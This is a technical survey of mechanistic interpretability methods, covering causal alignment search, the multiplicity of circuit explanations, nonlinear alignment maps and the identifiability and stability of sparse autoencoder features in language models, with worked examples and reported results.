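Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Let D₁ be 1 if the two items in the first pair differ and 0 if they match, and define D₂ the same way for the second pair. One neuron holds D₁ + D₂ and the other holds D₁ − D₂. If D₁ and D₂ are 0 and 1 in the base run, the neurons hold 1 and −1. If they are 1 and 0 in the source run, the neurons hold 1 and 1. Copying the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run changes nothing, and copying the second neuron's value changes both D₁ and D₂. But half the sum of the two neurons is D₁, and we can copy that quantity while keeping D₂ fixed. Apart from scale, this amounts to rotating the activations by 45 degrees before the swap and rotating them back afterwards.

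Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates to give each variable of the algorithm.
2. The program rotates the activations from a base and a source run, swaps the coordinates for one variable, rotates the result back and lets the network finish.
3. It compares the network's answer with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation to make them agree more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.
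4. The researcher measures the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with pairs, earlier researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but could match them after a rotation. A rotation is a linear map, so this method assumes that networks represent variables linearly, as does much of the research on language models. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation, but small recurrent networks that repeat sequences use nonlinear ones.

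### Counting the explanations of a small network

High accuracy shows that one explanation fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many others fit equally well. They used networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR could check for "at least one but not both", while another could check for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

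In one of their two strategies, the researchers looked for circuits first. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections, and they called it perfect if it still computed XOR correctly when they removed everything else. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

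A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". Either label may belong to a valid interpretation, as long as the labels of later neurons are consistent with it.

The other strategy was to start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms and found alignments with 100 per cent accuracy for both. There were 159 in total, not counting any alignment contained in a larger one.

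As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

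Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is probably because the network then has fewer spare neurons for each gate. Large language models perform many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations per task than their size suggests, but nobody can count all the explanations to check.

Some of these counts exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a connection that has no effect, although few people would call them different explanations. But this doesn't explain why two different algorithms both had perfect alignments. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were again only three neurons wide, so this is limited evidence about large networks. They accept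 that the problem might disappear in large networks, but say that somebody would have to show why.

### Many circuits in language models

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task they used, a model saw a series of random words, then the beginning of that series again, and had to predict the next word. They extracted circuits using words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. They did this three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

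The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average only 39 per cent of their combined connections, and circuits from different bands shared 37 per cent. These differences might suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Further tests, however, suggested that the extraction method had picked different sets of connections from what was largely one mechanism. Circuits from repeated extractions in the same band worked almost equally well on each other's test data. In all the models above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance. When the researchers copied activations from a run with words of one frequency into a run with words of another, the output of these models followed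 the source run at least 94 per cent of the time.

The tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to use two separate rules and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same procedure then found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. Transfer between frequency bands was imperfect. In the largest model, circuits from common words were 72 per cent accurate on rare words, compared with 92 per cent the other way round. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits from rare words. They did not look for differences at particular word positions or among features within a component.

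A common way of testing circuits can make them look more complete than they are. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including connections that the extraction method rejected. For the connections shared by all five conditions, this raised the apparent accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

These results make the large number of circuits less worrying, because circuits that share few connections may still perform the same computation. The results do not show that only one algorithm fits that computation.

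### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
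- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks roughly meet these conditions. For instance, they prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all the information about their input, if we ignore rounding.

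The task with pairs shows how an alignment map can mislead. When there are only two symbols, another algorithm gives the same answers. It checks whether x₁ equals x₃ and whether x₂ equals x₄, and answers yes if the results of these two checks agree. The hand-built network clearly does not work this way, because it never compares x₁ with x₃. But suppose we add a layer at the start that simply copies the four symbols. A nonlinear alignment map can turn the activations of this layer into

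(E₁, x₃, E₂, x₄)

where E₁ records whether x₁ equals x₃, and E₂ whether x₂ equals x₄. This map is invertible, since E₁ and x₃ determine x₁, and E₂ and x₄ determine x₂. If we swap E₁ and convert back, x₁ flips whenever it has to, and the rest of the network gives the answer that the rival algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent, although the comparison of x₁ with x₃ took place only in the alignment map.

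A swap usually creates a combination of values that no real input would produce. In the general theorem, the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, so it can convert each such combination back into activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether one could learn such maps in practice. In a network trained on the task with pairs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network no longer held the intermediate variables there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were.

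They also used Pythia models and sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to", which should continue with "Anna". The one intermediate variable in their algorithm records whether the giver is named first or second. With nonlinear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100 per cent even in models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the alignment map must have supplied what was missing. The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, so it does not cover this result. With linear maps, the accuracy came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

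The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences, but not when those sentences contained new names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work elsewhere.

Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing which maps to allow. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly, but if we allow any map, the test can no longer fail. They know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between. Linear maps are not completely reliable either, because their accuracy was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

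### Which alignment maps should count?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They grant that a network implements an algorithm if any alignment map fits, because such a map would let us control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation in this weak sense explains what the network does. A good explanation should also help us predict the network's behaviour on inputs we have not tried.

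One example is a child who does the task correctly with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, we would conclude that the supposed variable "same" was narrower than we thought.

New symbols can also distinguish the two algorithms for this task. Given a circle, a star, a circle and a square, the original algorithm returns yes because neither pair matches, while the rival returns no because the first and third symbols match but the second and fourth do not. A test with three or more symbols could rule out either algorithm, or both.

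On this view, linear maps are useful because later layers can easily read a linear representation, so a variable found with a linear map is more likely to be one that the network uses. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict a language model's behaviour on new versions of a task. But they expect the right restriction on maps to differ between kinds of system, and possibly between tasks. They replace the search for a single correct map with a test that a map can fail, which seems a clear improvement, although more than one map may pass.

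Another response is that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network, a pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues consider. *Position*, a 2026 paper on interpretability by Shruti Joshi and others, objects that an explanation's success on one set of inputs is evidence that it will work on new inputs only if that success rules out explanations that would work on the first set but fail on the new ones. It notes that edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and that probes can fail when the data change. The pragmatic view is reasonable for someone who will use the network only on the kinds of input already tested, but for anyone else the choice between explanations still matters.

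### Testing whether two models match

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) avoids choosing a single explanation by counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two models work in the same way without first specifying how they work.

The test creates variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. If the two models use the same algorithm, the variant and the other model should each be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

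Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

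If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that matches it. But the earlier difficulties remain. Researchers must already have found a circuit before they can make variants of a language model, and that circuit may not be unique. The test also compares representations linearly again.

### What a located variable allows us to claim

*Position* distinguishes claims about correlations, interventions and counterfactuals. Its example is a case in which researchers believe they have found the part of a language model that makes it refuse harmful requests.

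If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer doesn't necessarily cause the refusal, since an earlier layer might affect both these activations and the answer.

If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we can claim that they affect refusal on the prompts tested. They may not be the only mechanism, since other components may be able to produce the same effect, and some take over when researchers disable the usual ones. The effect may also differ for a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

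A counterfactual claim is about a particular case, such as whether the model would have refused a certain jailbreak if the activations had been different. We cannot infer this from an average effect. Suppose a change to the activations raises the number of refusals from 60 to 90 out of 100 harmful prompts. The change may have turned 30 harmful answers into refusals, or it may have turned 35 harmful answers into refusals and 5 refusals into harmful answers.

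*Position* regards counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a precisely stated change to the activations, because researchers can make that change and rerun the same prompt. The paper is right about claims such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful". Checking this requires knowing which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm, and different alignment maps may give different answers.

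Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They based this on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous wording more than wrong findings.

### When a variable keeps its role on new inputs

A new prompt does not change a network's weights, so every mechanism at the level of neurons stays the same, but the activations may no longer stand for the same variable. In the simplified hand-built network, B₁ aligns perfectly with h₁ and h₂ as long as every symbol is 0 or 1. Suppose we add a symbol with the code 2 and give the network 0, 1, 0, 2. Neither pair matches, so the answer should be yes, but y is |1 − 2| = 1 and the network answers no. The neurons measure how far apart two symbols are, which was equivalent to "same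 or different" only for the old symbols. We can see this from the neurons' formulas, but no interchange intervention on the old inputs could have revealed it.

Such formulas are much harder to read in a language model, so researchers have to rely more on varied tests. *Position* notes that if two concepts always change together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every harmful prompt in a test set is also rude, a variable that seems to represent harm may actually represent rudeness. Including polite harmful prompts and rude harmless ones would help tell them apart.

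When a new jailbreak succeeds, it also matters why the refusal variable didn't prevent it. The prompt may have kept the variable low, in which case raising it should still make the model refuse. Or the variable may have been as high as usual while the model answered anyway, in which case the variable no longer has the effect that the researchers found. They can distinguish these cases by reading the activations on the new prompt and then changing them.

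## Do learned feature dictionaries recover a network's causal variables?

An alignment map can only locate variables that researchers have thought of. To find others, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites a larger network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Researchers often hope these features are the variables the larger network uses.

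### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model may have 768 activations in a layer but many more than 768 concepts to represent. The usual assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. The activations for a text are then the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by a strength. A sparse autoencoder estimates the strengths z from the activations x, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

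z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, W and b are also learned, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. A feature is active if its strength is not zero. One common version of training minimises

the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where the second term, the L1 penalty, favours solutions with few active features. Another version, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

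Without sparsity, the dictionary D would not be unique. For any invertible matrix A, Dz equals (DA)(A⁻¹z), so DA reconstructs the activations just as well.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the network represents law by the direction (1, 0), medicine by (0, 1) and sport by (1, 1). If every text has exactly one topic, the activations lie on three lines from the origin. A law text of strength 3 gives (3, 0), and a sport text of strength 2 gives (2, 2). A dictionary that may use only one feature per text needs a direction along each line, so the three topic directions are the only solution, apart from their order and scale. A dictionary with only the law and medicine directions could also reconstruct every activation, but it would need two features for sport.

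The solution is unique only because each text has one topic. If some texts were about both law and medicine, (2, 2) could be either a sport text of strength 2 or a text about law and medicine, each with strength 2.

### What the theory requires

Researchers studied this problem, called dictionary learning, long before they applied it to language models. Suppose two sets of strengths, z and z′, each have at most k active features and give the same activations. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k entries that are not zero. The restricted isometry property rules this out. It requires that for every v with so few nonzero entries,

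(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for some δ below 1. If we know the dictionary, this makes the strengths unique. If we have to learn the dictionary too, the data must also contain enough different combinations of features at enough different strengths.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a uniqueness theorem that does not require us to know the number of features n. Its main conditions are:

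- Each input combines at most a small, fixed number of features, none with a negative strength.
- Each feature is reasonably strong, on average, when it is present.
- The features' directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n.

Any other dictionary that meets these conditions has nearly the same features, except that it may split one feature into several. Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training method finds all the features if their directions are random.

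The last condition is hard to meet. In a simulation with 256 features, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6 per cent. With 10,000 features, the threshold is 1 per cent. Real concepts must often co-occur more than that, since far more than 1 per cent of texts that mention a court also mention a judge.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, examine features whose directions overlap. In one example, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.2 and 0. No method could correct this from the activations alone, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activations. Cui and colleagues prove that their autoencoder recovers every feature in the limit where almost every input has at most one feature, but show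 that it can fail otherwise. This result is compatible with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which allows several features per input but requires their directions to be nearly perpendicular.

### The same dictionary with different active features

These theorems compare a dictionary with the true features, which nobody knows for a real language model. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask instead whether two training runs would agree. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, separate runs give almost the same dictionary and almost the same feature strengths, apart from order and signs.

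Two runs can learn the same dictionary and still disagree about which features are active. Suppose both learn the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each may use two features per input. One run can write the activations (3, 3) as three times the first direction plus three times the second, while the other writes them as the third direction plus the fourth. Both decompositions are exact, but they have no active features in common.

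Nelson and colleagues prove that the dictionaries and feature strengths from two runs nearly match if three conditions hold. Both runs must reconstruct the activations almost exactly, the restricted isometry property must hold for the feature combinations that actually occur, and the features must occur in varied combinations and strengths. Checking the property only for combinations that occur is practical, since a large dictionary has too many possible combinations to check them all. But the guarantee applies only to inputs like those in training, and two runs could agree on the wrong features.

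They tested several changes to TopK, adding each on top of the previous ones. The first allows negative strengths, so that one direction can represent two opposite concepts. The second penalises violations of the restricted isometry property, and the third lets the encoder choose the active features over several steps. Each dictionary had 4,096 features, with 40 active at a time for the language model Pythia-160M. In the table, similarity is the average cosine between matched directions. Overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

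| | Simulated data: similarity | Simulated data: overlap | Pythia-160M: similarity | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% |
| With the penalty too | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% |
| With a multistep encoder too | 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.80 | 38% |

The full method was almost perfectly stable on simulated data but the least stable on Pythia, even though it rebuilt Pythia's activations most accurately. Nelson and colleagues attribute this instability mainly to the difficulty of optimisation. The theorem may also have little bearing on the Pythia result, because it requires almost exact reconstruction. On activations scaled to length 1, the squared error was 0.148 for Pythia, compared with 0.001 for the simulated data.

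### How many features recur?

The best-known test of stability is by Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired features from two runs to maximize the similarity between their directions. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and by decoder directions paired it with the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

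By this measure, two runs on Pythia-160M with about 32,000 features each shared 42 per cent of them. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. The proportion of unshared features fell only slowly as runs were added. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Earlier results had been more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty, and they found that autoencoders trained with this penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

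Chen and colleagues developed a training method that adjusts how often each feature is active. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method's most strongly active features were more consistent across seeds than TopK's. But the L1 penalty gave more consistent features than the new method in three of four comparisons.

The features that fail to recur may matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

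Different runs found much the same subspace for the unstable features but divided it into different directions, so these features were not just noise. This resembles block-identifiability. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable autoencoders by pooling distinct features from several runs, and these explained as much of the variance. However, a dictionary can perform well without being reproducible, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes.

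### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation of why dictionaries differ even if a network has one true set of features. They assume that the activations are exact sums of at most K features, called atoms, and that the atoms' directions satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property. They prove that if the inputs include enough combinations of atoms, any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least 2K features for some inputs. In the example with three topics, K is 1, and the dictionary without sport needs two features for a sport text.

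A real autoencoder usually has room for only some of the atoms. The theory's recovery principle is that a good dictionary of size m will contain every atom whose frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms outside the m most common ones, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The proof assumes that the sparsity is set correctly and that no atom always accompanies another. (A separate theorem covers atoms arranged in families, such as "pet" and "dog".)

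The guarantee is weak for large dictionaries. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size m. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero.

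These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or only 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. The common features may be quite stable even if most of the rare ones are not.

Researchers had often seen a broad feature in a small dictionary split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The theory also predicts that if the broad feature is an atom, it should return once the dictionary is large enough. With 512 features, one feature responded to at least 88 per cent of the words in each of four groups that begin with "a". With 2,048 features, the broadest remaining feature responded to only 24 per cent of the words beginning with "ab". With 131,072 features, a single feature again responded to at least 93 per cent of the words in every group. However, the splitting disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more active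 features, so it may come mainly from an overly strict sparsity limit.

The experiments are good evidence that large dictionaries converge on many of the same common features, at least in embedding models. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on the internal layers of language models. Their theory describes what a network's activations contain, but the later layers need not use all of it.

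### Learning from pairs of texts

Causal representation learning usually relies on change to identify variables, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder treats its inputs as an unordered collection. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) instead train an autoencoder on the differences between pairs of texts, without needing labels for which concepts differ.

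Suppose one review praises a hotel and another criticises a restaurant. Sentiment and topic differ, but the language is the same. If the network represents concepts linearly, the difference between the two embeddings is

δ = A_V c

where c lists the changes in the concepts that vary somewhere in the data, and the columns of A_V are their directions. Concepts that never differ within a pair cancel out. The method therefore needs at least as many activations as varying concepts, but the total number of concepts can be much larger.

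The autoencoder reconstructs δ while keeping the average number of changed concepts below a limit. Suppose half the pairs differ only in sentiment and half only in topic. An encoder that represents the two concepts separately changes one output per pair, while one that represents their sum and difference changes two. The limit therefore favours the separate concepts, much as mechanism sparsity favours variables with fewer arrows in their causal graph.

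Now suppose that sentiment and topic both change in every pair, by unrelated amounts. Both encoders' outputs then show two changes almost every time, so sparsity does not favour either encoder. If the change in topic is always the same multiple of the change in sentiment, all the differences lie on one line, and any number of pairs will reveal only one combined direction.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the varying concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if, for each concept, every other concept sometimes changes while that one stays the same. The concepts need not change one at a time. With three concepts, it is enough if some pairs change the first two, some the last two, and some the first and third. The proof also sets the limit equal to the true average number of changes, which nobody knows for ordinary text. In tests on several language models, the method often outperformed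 ordinary sparse autoencoders and some methods that need labels.

A milder problem arises when one concept always implies another. Suppose every text about dogs is also about pets, the direction for "pet" is (1, 0) and the direction for "dog" is (0, 1). A text with strength 2 for "pet" and 1 for "dog" has activations (2, 1). But if the direction for "dog" were (−1, 1), strengths of 3 and 1 would give the same activations. Peng and colleagues point out that the same texts activate each feature in such solutions, so the difference is harmless for describing texts. It matters for interventions, because adding (−1, 1) to the activations also removes some of "pet", while adding (0, 1) does not.

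### Learning from the order of words

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use changes from one token to the next. Their model of the activations xₜ at token t is

xₜ = A zₜ

zₜ = Σ B_τ zₜ₋τ + M zₜ + εₜ

where zₜ is the list of features, B_τ contains the effects of features τ tokens earlier, M contains the effects of features on one another at the same token, and εₜ is independent noise. The preceding text varies while A stays the same, so the past acts as an auxiliary variable. They model the noise as non-Gaussian to rule out rotated solutions. If the past varies enough and the features have sparse links, each feature is identifiable up to order and scale. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, prove a related result for models that generate images, also using sparse links between concepts.

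Making every relation linear lets the method handle many more variables. On simulated data with up to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered features had a mean correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. A nonlinear method tested for comparison ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

Song and colleagues then trained the model on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M. In legal texts, it linked a feature for "appeals" to a later one for "affirmed", the word a higher court uses when it upholds a decision. It also linked adjectives of nationality to the nouns that usually follow them. But most of their examples come from a model with 3,072 features for 768 activations. The theorem doesn't cover that model, because it assumes an invertible linear map from activations to features, which requires equal numbers of each.

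The arrows may also reflect word order in the text rather than influence between features inside the network. Court judgments contain "appeals" before "affirmed", so the "affirmed" feature would follow the "appeals" feature even if the first had no influence on the second. One could test for influence by reducing the "appeals" feature while keeping the text the same, and checking whether the "affirmed" feature becomes weaker.

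### What makes a feature a causal variable?

Researchers use "real feature" to mean several different things. A feature that responds to legal citations could have any of these properties:

- It is stable if other training runs also find it.
- It is interpretable if a short description, such as "legal citations", predicts when it is active.
- It affects the output if changing its strength changes the model's predictions.
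- Its effect is invariant across a set of environments, such as court judgments, news reports and emails, if the same change has the same effect in all of them.

A feature can be interpretable without being stable. One feature that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two runs responded to abbreviated country names in citations of the United States Supreme Court, and its description predicted its activity well. In the tests by Nelson and colleagues, stability varied widely between methods, but all four dictionaries detected a set of known concepts with about 91 per cent accuracy. Interpretability is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Position*, the 2026 paper on interpretability, notes that automatic scoring can give high marks even to random structure.

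The evidence so far covers the first three properties unevenly:

| | Stable | Interpretable | Affects the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems on ordinary sparse autoencoders | Yes, under their assumptions | Not covered | Not covered |
| Paulo and Belrose | 30 to 42% of features | Many, including unstable ones | Not tested |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Some features | Unstable ones mostly reflect surface details | Mainly the stable ones |
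| Experiments by Peng and colleagues | Many common features, across sizes and datasets | Some match known categories | Not tested |
| Joshi and colleagues | Yes, if concepts vary separately | Yes, for concepts in several text datasets | Indirectly, by predicting changed embeddings |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, under the theorem's assumptions | Yes, in selected examples | Not shown by the arrows alone |

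None of these theorems establishes the fourth property, because they describe the activations and not what later layers do with them. The final embedding is a partial exception. If the output scores are inner products of this embedding with each word's unembedding, adding a vector v changes the log ratio of "rain" to "sun" by

v · (g(rain) − g(sun))

whatever the text. This effect is invariant because of how the network is built, so it holds for a meaningless direction as well as for a real concept. The change in probability still depends on the text. If "rain" is a million times less likely than "sun", making it ten times more likely hardly matters.

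In earlier layers, a feature's effect on the output passes through nonlinear steps that also depend on the rest of the text. To measure whether that effect is invariant, researchers therefore have to make the same change to the feature in court judgments, news reports and emails, and compare how the output changes. A feature that recurs in every training run could still fail this test.
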